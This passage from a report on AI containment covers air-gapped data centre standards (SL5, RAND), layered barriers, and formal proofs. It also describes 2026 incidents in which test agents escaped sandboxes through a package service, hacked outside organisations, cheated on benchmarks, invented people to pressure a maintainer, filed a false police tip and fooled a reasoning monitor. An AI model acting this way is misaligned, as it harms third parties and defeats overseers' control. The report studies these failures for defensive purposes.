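Sagan illustrated the first of these with aircraft engines. Extra engines make it less likely that every engine will stop, but more likely that at least one will catch fire and destroy the aircraft.

The same trade-off can limit how many layers are worth adding to a container. Suppose each layer independently fails against 1% of attacks, but also has a one in 10,000 chance of introducing a flaw that opens the whole container. A container with one layer then fails about 1% of the time, and one with two layers fails about 0.03% of the time. A third layer doesn't reduce the risk further, and a fourth raises it to 0.04%. Monitoring software is a likely source of such flaws, because it has to read whatever a hostile model writes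 and often has access to every other part of the system.

A safety measure can cause an accident, as one did at the Fermi-1 nuclear reactor in Michigan. In October 1966, two fuel assemblies there partly melted after a loose piece of zirconium blocked almost all the coolant flowing to them. Touran (2022) explains that the piece came from a structure that the builders had added in 1959 to limit the damage from a severe accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* adds that the zirconium was not necessary for this purpose. Guillotine's immolation level carries a similar risk, since a false alarm could set off equipment that can burn or flood a building full of staff.

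Ghaffarzadegan simulated a growing guard force to test Sagan's reasons why adding guards could reduce security. Common-mode error reduced security as the force grew, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the force more vulnerable to a traitor.

Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that extra guards can also make a traitor less dangerous. A site with enough guards can require two people to be present for every critical task. If three attackers struck, one traitor among five guards could be disastrous, but one among 20 probably would not be. Bunn also showed how much Sagan's conclusions depend on assumed numbers. In one of Sagan's models, each additional guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 percentage points, and a force of six is useless. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness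 by 5% of its current value, the force approaches complete effectiveness and stays there well beyond 15 guards. Nobody had published data that could show which model was more accurate. Bunn recommended collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in.

A container's keepers could do the same by testing it with and without a new layer. They should also count the people the layer brings in. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

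### Making layers fail separately

Knight and Leveson left open the possibility that diversity could be useful. They pointed out that hardware engineers make two designs different on purpose, by looking for causes that could make both fail and changing the designs to remove them.

Using **different suppliers** is the most obvious remedy, because a backdoor in one company's product may be absent from another's. But two suppliers may use the same chip or free software library, and both experiments suggest they may also make the same mistakes when a problem is difficult. The keepers therefore need to know what is inside each product, but suppliers may be unwilling to tell them.

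There is more reason to expect barriers to fail independently if they work on different physical principles. A malformed message might take over a hypervisor and then a firewall, because both are software that has to process it. It could not send data backwards through a data diode that has no return fibre, although a person could add a return path by connecting another cable.

**Separate staff** address that weakness. If the technicians who maintain the hypervisor cannot enter the room with the diode, bribing or deceiving one of them opens at most one layer. The separation has to extend to managers, because a security chief who can give orders to both teams is a common cause of failure. Separation also requires more people, and a small organisation may have too few on each team to follow Bunn's two-person rule.

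None of these measures separates the layers along the route the model's answers take. Every layer has to let an approved answer through, so an answer that is harmful but looks useful can pass them all while each works as intended. In a related warning, Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an AI able to gain control through its outputs could skip several layers, making the container shallower than it looked.

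Guillotine's layers can also fail together, because the physical kill switches are normally triggered by alarms from a detector that runs in the software hypervisor. If the model deceives the detector, the software may not restrict it and the switches may never operate, although the administrators can still act if they notice the problem themselves. A separate limit on outgoing data would reduce the dependence on the detector, because it does not have to judge what the model is trying to do.

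## How would an air-gapped AI data centre be built and run?

Two groups published plans for whole facilities in 2026. In March the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, released a draft standard for AI companies that want to develop their most powerful models behind an air gap. In August RAND published a design for a data centre that only runs finished models.

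Both plans aim for Security Level 5, the highest of the five levels that RAND defined in 2024. Each level corresponds to a kind of attacker it should withstand:

1. Amateurs
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. Criminal gangs and insiders
4. Routine operations by leading state agencies
5. Operations to which the most capable states give top priority

In its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, RAND finds that the lower levels require measures close to ordinary good practice, which most leading AI companies may already follow. The top level requires a different kind of building and different working practices.

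### The SL5 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard to withstand an attack by about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The attackers have years to work, up to $1 billion to spend, and infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Over two years, such an attack would involve 2,000 person-years of work. By comparison, Symantec guessed that Stuxnet took at most ten core developers six months, or five person-years.

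The main intended user is a company that is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. If they are right, an air gap is much more practical, because a model that doesn't serve the public needs no connection to it.

The facility has an outer zone, called the SL5 Network, and an inner zone of Weight Enclaves inside it. The SL5 Network has no connection to any outside network, and staff write code and run many of their experiments there. The Weight Enclaves hold the weights of the protected models and every system that needs direct access to those weights. Training, fine-tuning, answering queries and research on a model's internal calculations all happen in an enclave. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network cable may connect two enclaves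 directly.

The SL5 Network can still cover several sites, such as an office in San Francisco and data centres elsewhere. Every link between sites passes through two encryptors in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The network's air gap therefore depends partly on encryption, at least where a link crosses land that the company doesn't control. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether any long-distance link could withstand the attacker they have in mind, even with several encryptors.

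Hardware caps how fast data can leave an enclave, on the assumption that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must come out. The draft gives no figure and tells operators to set the cap according to the size of the model and the threat. To stay under a low cap, operators could remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combine many results into a summary. They could also have the model send out only a plan for an experiment, for a less capable model outside the enclave to carry out.

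The rooms follow an adapted version of ICD 705, the American rules for intelligence facilities. They have no windows unless a safety code requires them, and every entrance has two interlocking doors. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. The racks that run protected models also need their own shielding that weakens radio signals by a factor of ten billion, partly because an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions to send messages. A government agency accredits its own intelligence facilities, but here the company's security chief or site security manager would accredit the rooms. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance such self-certification provides.

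The company assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level, known as custodians, may enter the shielded area without an escort. Everyone else, including staff at the second-highest level, must have a custodian beside them throughout. Two authorised people must be present at all times. The company rescreens custodians every 13 months, but it can use only the sources that private employers may lawfully consult, and Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need the government's help to vet people well enough.

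This version of the draft has no measures specific to misaligned AI, so it gives less attention to what a model might do through the channels its operators want it to use.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) simplifies the problem by leaving out training. The data centre would use models already trained elsewhere to answer questions. The design divides the centre into strictly separated partitions and includes data diodes. Messages between partitions follow formally verified protocols, meaning protocols mathematically proved to meet their specifications. The design protects the secrecy and integrity of the weights, the algorithms, and the data that users exchange with the model.

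*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a design exercise that led to similar choices. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young listed the steps a data centre must carry out, cut every step and feature it could do without, and defined how each remaining part must behave. The resulting design is a special-purpose centre with fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and hardly any staff on site. It operates intermittently, and its users must tolerate delays. They concluded that adding controls to general-purpose computers has "limited upside".

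To see how a question might pass through a centre built from RAND's components, take an emergency planner who wants to know which hospitals to evacuate before a flood. The exact sequence here is an illustration:

1. The planner types the question at a terminal in an outer zone and attaches the latest river levels, because the model cannot look them up. The terminal converts everything into a message with a fixed format and a maximum length.
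2. The message crosses an inward diode. A verified program on the other side discards any message that doesn't match the format exactly.
3. The message reaches the partition that holds the weights. The model writes an answer there, using software that nobody can change while the centre is running.
4. The answer crosses an outward diode to a release zone. Another verified program checks its format and length, and holds it until the next scheduled release.
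5. The planner reads the answer at the terminal. If no answer arrives, the planner has to ask again without knowing what went wrong.

The proof of the program in step 2 can rule out many of the flaws that make a diode's receiving software vulnerable, but it can't show that the river levels are genuine or that the evacuation plan is good. The planner also completes a feedback loop between the two diodes.

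RAND limits the design to uses that can tolerate fixed software, little connectivity and restricted physical access. It recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design would not suit a public chatbot or a laboratory that changes its code every day.

The site where the model is trained would also need comparable protection, because a thief who could not get into RAND's centre might steal the same weights from the company that trained them. The two designs therefore complement each other, since a company could train a model under the SL5 standard and then carry one copy to a centre like RAND's.

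RAND says such a centre could be built today with proven technologies. But it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so this is a judgement about the components, not a test of a finished building.

### An ordinary working day

In a hypothetical laboratory that follows the SL5 draft, a research team wants to add documents to a training set, change the training code and run an experiment. One of the team's machines has also broken down.

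**Loading data** brings material from the outside world into the SL5 Network. The material first goes through a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, where automated detectors look for poisoned data, instructions meant to subvert a model, and other hostile content. Staff review what the detectors flag. If the set contains a billion documents and the detectors wrongly flag one in a thousand, a reviewer who spends a minute on each would need about eight years of full-time work to finish, so it is understandable that Thiergart and colleagues let operators review a sample. But the detailed rules don't require anyone to look at the documents that the detectors passed, which would include any attack good enough to fool them. Operators do have to record which version of a detector screened each file, so that they can scan old files again when detection improves.

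**Updating code** means moving a program from the wider network into an enclave. Staff test the program and sign it cryptographically, and the accelerators (the specialised chips that do most of a model's calculations) run only signed code. Nobody may write or try out code interactively inside the enclave, so even a small correction has to go through the whole process again.

An attacker who controls the host computer might still leak data by running several signed programs in a particular order, even if none of them leaks anything by itself. The chip's firmware could prevent this by accepting only approved sequences, or engineers could merge the programs into larger ones and check each as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues find both approaches promising but are not sure that either will work for everything a laboratory does.

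**Running an experiment** may send code in the opposite direction. In the draft's main example, the protected model designs experiments inside its enclave, and they run in the wider SL5 Network. Humans have not fully reviewed this code, so it is confined to a restricted physical or virtual machine with few privileges. The outbound cap also applies, but it offers little protection because a harmful program can be very short.

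This is probably the day's most useful crossing for a hostile model, because the model can run a program outside its enclave, learn from the result and try again. If it got out of the confined machine, the outer air gap would still separate it from the internet. A laboratory that was seriously worried about its own model could run each experiment on a separate physical machine and wipe the machine afterwards, though it could then run fewer experiments.

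**Repairing hardware** requires people and parts to enter the shielded area. A technician from the manufacturer enters through the interlocking doors and works while a custodian escorts them, and someone logs everything the technician does. Before installation, staff check critical parts for tampering and counterfeits, using X-rays if necessary, and test the security features of a sample of new accelerators.

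These rules are manageable for one repair but not for thousands. If the site has 100,000 accelerators and 5% of them fail each year, it needs about 14 repairs a day. If each repair takes two custodians an hour, that adds up to about 28 hours of custodians' time every day. Companies normally return broken parts to the manufacturer under warranty, but this laboratory might prefer to destroy them on site so that nobody can recover data from them.

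Most of these crossings would be rare in a centre like RAND's. It needs no training data because it does no training, and its software is fixed. Since its users can tolerate delays, the operators could leave broken machines switched off and send in a team to replace them all in one visit. Questions and answers would still cross the boundary whenever the centre was in use.

### What isolation costs

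The biggest everyday drawback is probably slower research. A researcher on a connected network might fix a bug in ten attempts over an afternoon. If testing and signing each attempt takes a day, the same fix takes two working weeks inside an enclave. The wider SL5 Network has looser rules, but nobody there can look things up online either, and every new paper or software library has to go through the staging area.

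Encryption seems to slow the computers down much less. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, reports that its confidential computing system runs models at up to 98% of normal speed. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. The figure is the manufacturer's best case for running a model. The system covers groups of up to eight chips, but the SL5 draft requires encryption between all the AI chips in an enclave, and a large training run may use many thousands.

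Training across several sites would be very difficult. Sites that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights, and any transfer above an enclave's outbound cap must travel on encrypted disks. In a run of 100,000 steps over 100 days, for example, sites that exchanged updates after every step would do so about every 86 seconds. With one delivery of disks a day, each site would have to take 1,000 steps alone before receiving the others' updates. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily deliveries only as a speculative idea for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and accept that training across sites may be infeasible.

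Moving the weights on disks would also bypass the outbound cap, so their security in transit would depend on the encryption, the people who hold the keys and the couriers. A company could avoid the deliveries by doing the whole training run at one site, if it could find one with enough land and power.

The draft requires companies to invest in better screening of incoming data, but acknowledges that the necessary breakthroughs may not come. Without them, a laboratory can reduce the risk by bringing in less data, but its models would then have less to learn from. More sensitive detectors would catch more attacks but also produce more false alarms for staff to review.

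Hardware takes the longest. The draft calls for accelerators that can deny the host computer access to their memory and protect their contents from physical attack. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on a protected area in the host's main processor, and commercial manufacturers do not design against physical attacks. A chipmaker has to include such features before it finalises a design, so a company that wants them must ask years in advance. Buildings also need early planning. IAPS argues that including security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option.

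### Could a company switch within six months?

The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to do so. Given the lead times, companies would have to start preparing long before that decision. In six months, a company could disconnect outside networks, move its weights into enclaves and turn on the outbound caps, but it could not design a new chip, and it would struggle to build a shielded data centre or find and vet enough custodians.

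The company would therefore spend most of the money before deciding to switch, and it might never switch. The task force regards this as the price of keeping the option open. That is reasonable if the company would otherwise discover in 2028 that the necessary chips are three years away. But IAPS points out that a company doesn't bear all the harm a security breach does to society, and so is likely to spend too little on preventing one. A company with competitors has even less reason to pay for a building it may not need.

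Waiting until the last moment to switch has other disadvantages. If a model has spent a year on a connected network, a spy may already have copied it or planted a backdoor in it. Staff would also have to change their habits very quickly. The Pentagon's temporary ban on thumb drives met strong objections, and the SL5 draft would impose much tighter restrictions on people who may never have worked in a shielded room. A company could prepare by running one small project under the full rules, which would also show how much they slow the work.

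Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its successors autonomously. On either forecast, automated AI research, the main situation the SL5 standard is for, could arrive before SL5 does. The SL5 Task Force calls this order of events likely on the current path in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

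A company could adopt the measures that don't depend on new chips or buildings, such as caps on outbound data, signed code and two-person approval. These would fall short of SL5 but would make theft harder in the meantime.

### NIST's draft, and who has adopted what

In July 2026 NIST published a much less demanding document, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, identifies the main threats and gives basic recommendations. It divides a typical data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, management and access. The access zone connects the data centre to the organisation's wider network or the internet, and the storage zone may fetch data from outside systems and share models with outside parties. The SL5 draft prohibits these outside connections.

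They also leave out the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff, which related work is meant to cover. These are some of the areas where the SL5 draft requires the most. The documents differ partly because Guo and Tomlinson are laying the groundwork for future guidelines for ordinary AI data centres, and following their document is voluntary. The public comment period closed on 25 September 2026.

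No AI company has publicly adopted either the SL5 draft or RAND's design. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but according to its acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it. The SL5 Task Force says that even current best practice at the leading companies does not reach SL5.

Some parts are further along. Anthropic already limits how much data can leave its systems. It has also studied running its models with confidential computing as one way to protect their weights, but describes the work as early and has not committed to a design. Irregular, its partner in that research, calls the technology promising for models with dangerous capabilities. The leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important areas of work in AI security, a tamper-resistant hardware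 module for weights eighth, and formal verification ninth.

RAND's centre may well be easier to get built than a full SL5 laboratory. A government could order a single centre for a job that tolerates delays, without asking an AI company to change how it does research. A company that built an SL5 laboratory would have to accept slower work while its competitors carried on as before.

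## What happened when AI agents were tested in closed environments?

No AI company is known to have built a vault, but several organisations have run capable agents in environments they believed were closed or at least under control. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all found that agents under test had acted against real organisations. Most of these tests measured how well a model could hack, so that developers could decide what safeguards it needed. To see a model's full ability, testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking, so containment depends more on the environment.

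### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without a direct internet connection, and in most cases also meant to isolate them from one another. Because the agents needed software packages, OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that fetched packages from the internet, a commercial product called Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report explain how the agents got out through this service.

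On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. The notes formed what Lampson called a storage channel, and the agents soon used it to share ways of reaching the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access at about this time |
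| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the service | Staff traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff took it offline, closed the routes they had found, rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet by a new route and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, after Hugging Face announced a break-in |
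| 19–21 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Responded to an alert, began stopping the tests, connected them to the break-in and disclosed it |

The agents first had this unintended internet access 54 days before OpenAI began stopping the tests. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI admits that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals, and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' notes.

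The agents got out through a permitted service that had previously unknown flaws. OpenAI closed one set of routes but kept the service, and the agents were back on the internet about two days after the rebuilt version came online. The agents also used the service to get around their isolation from one another, so it was a common-cause failure that defeated both barriers.

On 19 July, agents used a publicly known, unpatched flaw in the kernel of the machine they were running on to take it over and move through the connected network. This happened after the Hugging Face break-in and did not contribute to it.

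At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and took complete control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some agents read the notes and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

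### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

All four incidents happened in environments built by an outside partner, which was Irregular for the first three. The environments were supposed to have no internet access, and Claude was told in its instructions that they had none. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open, so the models could use it without defeating any barrier.

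The harm varied. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic added in September that the model had also deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

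The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, while the January one went unnoticed for about seven. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review and notified Irregular and the affected organisations four days later.

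The first three incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts, and a sample would probably miss events this rare. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no other cases of similar severity.

### Tests with internet access on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking exercise in July. AISI had connected the exercise to the internet so that agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and an OpenAI model took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

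AISI's security staff noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and contained the incident within about an hour. They found no resulting harm. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. But the setup did not effectively limit what the agents could do to people and systems outside.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

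Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, used a form to send the police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The boundary was a list of rules in the model's instructions, which prohibited logging in, buying things and several other actions, but it failed because it did not mention submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

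### What the incidents reveal about air gaps

None of these environments was air-gapped. They relied on software settings, written instructions or both.

| Case | Was internet access intended? | Main boundary | Gap | Longest known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only through controlled services | Software | Permitted service with unknown flaws | 54 days |
| Anthropic's four incidents | No | Software settings | Wrong configuration | About seven months |
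| AISI | Yes | Sandbox around AISI's own systems | Few limits on activity online | Three days |
| Anthropic's October cases | Yes | Instructions and limits on tools | Missing rules and ways round restrictions | About two months |

The incidents therefore can't show how often a true air gap would fail against an AI agent, but they show that a laboratory can be wrong for months about whether an environment is isolated. A missing cable is easier to verify than a network setting, but people can also be wrong about physical separation. For example, the classified American networks that agent.btz infected had limited connections to the internet.

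A working air gap would have blocked the routes the agents used at OpenAI and in the environments built by Anthropic's partner. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. AISI's agents were supposed to have internet access, so an air gap would have made it a different test.

An air gap would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from taking over machines inside the network. In a vault, a hostile model could do the same to the systems that control what crosses the boundary, such as the program that checks outgoing messages or the one that limits their rate. A physical limit on outgoing data would still work, but a limit enforced only by software on the compromised machines might not. The vault's operators would also need a way to supply software packages without an automatic service like OpenAI's.

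The incidents are also a poor guide to how agents usually behave. Most happened in tests where models were instructed to hack and safeguards were switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that such tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles. But people who run a vault have good reason to study this behaviour, since they want to know what a hostile model might do.

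### How the laboratories changed their tests

OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment and at first also blocked all outgoing network access. Its new rules prohibit high-risk work from having any direct or indirect connection to the live internet, although some of it may use saved web pages. Two separate layers of network controls must enforce this, so that a single compromised service no longer gives access to the internet. OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. After the most serious kind of alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The test that set off the alert on 27 June might well have stopped that day under this rule.

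Under the new rules Anthropic published on 31 August, hacking tests should by default run in a hardened sandbox without internet access, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, and confirm that each task has a solution. Testers should instruct the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet. The rules apply to outside partners as well as to Anthropic.

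In October Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports. According to Bot Mutiny, access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". The change is therefore temporary and not a commitment to air-gapped testing.

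The August rules still permit one outside connection, to the servers that run the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, written before the July disclosures, explains why even one approved destination can be risky. An outsider reported a case in which Claude was working in a customer's sandbox that could contact Anthropic's servers, as the product required. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to send the customer's other files to someone else's Anthropic account. The sandbox had worked as designed. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination means approving everything a program can do there. A vault avoids this particular problem because the model runs inside it.

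Internet access used to be the default in AISI's hacking tests. AISI now requires its staff to justify it, and is adding monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. The guidance is for organisations that test AI agents with access to tools, credentials or networks, or with reduced safeguards. It does not cover systems in ordinary use. The agency advises testers to work out in advance how an agent might misuse its access, issue credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Several of these steps address problems that OpenAI had, such as a credential that many agents shared and an alert that did not lead to a shutdown.

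METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published a report on the OpenAI case. METR also signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and transcripts.

### Would better isolation have been enough?

The incidents started an argument about whether to blame the containers or the models. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who tries hard to avoid working on AI, aims mostly to "referee arguments made by others" in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026).

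One side holds that competent isolation would have been enough. Green's account of OpenAI's mistakes supports this view. A team saw an agent posting notes in May and did nothing, the repair in July was a "band-aid", and the kernel flaw had been public for weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes a similar case about Anthropic. It blames the companies' testing arrangements and denies that the wider pattern is one of models escaping. Dutta's argument for data diodes also fits this view.

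Anthropic's engineers give a more general reason to put containment first. A firm boundary limits what a model can do, whereas training and filters change only what it tends to do. One of their filters catches about 83% of the actions in which Claude goes beyond what a user wanted, but misses the rest.

The other side argues that agents that keep looking for a way out will eventually find one in any boundary people can build and maintain, so developers must also change what the agents are trying to do. OpenAI warns that agents may find a single wrong setting in an otherwise perfect environment, and that defenders should expect them to discover unknown flaws. Anthropic's engineers observe that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting round restrictions "nobody thought to write down". Anthropic concludes in its September assessment that Claude should behave well even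 when other layers fail.

Green adds that the escapes were continuing. In late September OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after an agent used a supporting network service to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI had described its new controls a month earlier, but the old ones may have failed here, since OpenAI had said in August that some research systems still needed upgrading.

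The first side is convincing about most of what went wrong in 2026. Anthropic and its partner could have found the open connection by testing for it, and OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents. But the second side has the better argument about software boundaries that people must keep repairing. Patching known flaws would not have been enough at OpenAI, because the agents escaped through unknown flaws and found a new route within days of losing the old one.

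That argument is harder to extend to every practical boundary. OpenAI's agents got out through a service that was connected to the internet. If there had been no cable to the outside, more attempts would not have helped them send data over one, though they might have helped them find a radio signal or a person willing to carry something out.

Some evidence suggests that developers can change how hard agents try to escape closed environments. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden systems increasingly often during one training run, in which they were sometimes rewarded for it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than it had before this training. Removing such tasks should therefore help, although Anthropic doesn't think they are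 the only cause.

Establishing that training has worked is much harder. In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, which concern the model's aims and conduct, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September Anthropic had changed its mind. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. Its pre-release checks had not indicated anything this severe. In a later test, a monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

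In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. The research model that stopped on its own may have done so by chance, since it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it.

Laboratories would still need a secure boundary even if agents tried to escape far less often. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ordinary customers could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure in these tests. Suppose that one run in 100 would otherwise include an escape attempt, and that these measures cut this to one in 10,000. A laboratory that ran as many tests as Anthropic first reviewed would still see about 14 attempts, and its boundary would have to stop all of them.

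## What can a formal proof establish about a container?

If a sandbox has stopped 14 escape attempts, that shows only how it performs against those 14. A formal proof can cover every possible attempt of a certain kind, including ones nobody has thought of. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the container, so it applies to the real container only as far as that description is accurate.

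### How a computer checks a proof

A machine-checked proof has three parts. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must do. The model is a mathematical description of how the system works, ideally derived from its code. The derivation is a series of logical steps from the model to the specification, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step.

Take a program that limits what leaves a vault to 1,000 bytes a day. It keeps a count, *c*, of the bytes it has sent since midnight. When a message of *n* bytes arrives, the program sends it only if *c* + *n* is at most 1,000, and then adds *n* to *c*. The specification is that *c* never exceeds 1,000. The derivation needs two steps:

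1. At midnight *c* is 0, which is within the limit.
2. If *c* is within the limit before a message arrives, it is within the limit afterwards, because the program either leaves *c* alone or raises it to a total that it has just checked.

Together these steps prove that the limit holds for any number of messages, of any length and in any order. No tester could try all those sequences. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) lists covering every case among the reasons formal methods are "a qualitative leap in assurance" over ordinary software development.

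The National Academies also warn that a model may fail to capture a program's hardware or other surroundings. The derivation above treats *c* as an ordinary whole number. Suppose the real computer stores it in 16 bits, so the count returns to zero after 65,535. If *c* is already 1,000, a message of 65,000 bytes brings the total to 66,000, which the computer records as 464. The program then sends the message, which is 65 times the daily limit. The derivation contains no mistake, but it describes a computer with different arithmetic. If the engineers include 16-bit arithmetic in the model, step 2 fails, which exposes the bug.

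Nobody has to trust the person or program that wrote a formal proof, because a checker can verify it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the checker is itself a small program that has been proved correct, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing. Machine checking also makes very long proofs usable. The 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map relied on a computer calculation. A machine-checked version followed in 2005 and took about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). People still have to read the specification, because a checker cannot verify that it expresses what they wanted.

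Security papers also use the word "formal" for much weaker arguments. Srinivasan and Vasu present their claim about the broadcast-fed AI terminal as a theorem, but their proof consists only of labeling each of the terminal's interfaces by who can reach it and noting that none is labeled "remote". They say explicitly that they do not claim the terminal's software is free of exploitable flaws. A proof about the code could rule out some of those flaws.

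### Noninterference

A limit on bytes controls how much leaves a container but not what it reveals. In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a property that deals with secrecy directly. Noninterference means that nothing done on the secret side changes what an observer on the open side can see. For a program with one secret input and one open input, it requires that

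out(*s*₁, *p*) = out(*s*₂, *p*) for every open input *p* and every pair of secret inputs *s*₁ and *s*₂,

where "out" is everything that the open observer sees. In other words, two runs that differ only in their secret inputs must look the same from outside. Goguen and Meseguer's own version concerns a system that takes commands from several users. If someone deletes all the commands that the secret users gave, the open users must see exactly what they saw before.

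Lampson doubted that anyone could list every channel through which a program might leak. Noninterference does not require such a list. Engineers must describe everything the outside observer can see, and the proof covers every route to those observations within the model. Bell–LaPadula regulates reading and writing, so it can miss a leak through something nobody thought of as a file.

Lampson's tax calculator makes a convenient example. The customer's income is secret, and the owner of the program may see only the bill, which depends on the number of forms:

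```
forms  = open input
income = secret input
tax    = income × 0.2
send the owner a bill for forms × 3
```

This program passes because the owner sees 3 × forms. Income does not appear in that expression, so the two sides of the equation are equal for every pair of incomes. A customer with five forms pays $15 whether they earn $20,000 or $90,000.

Now suppose the program's author changes the third line:

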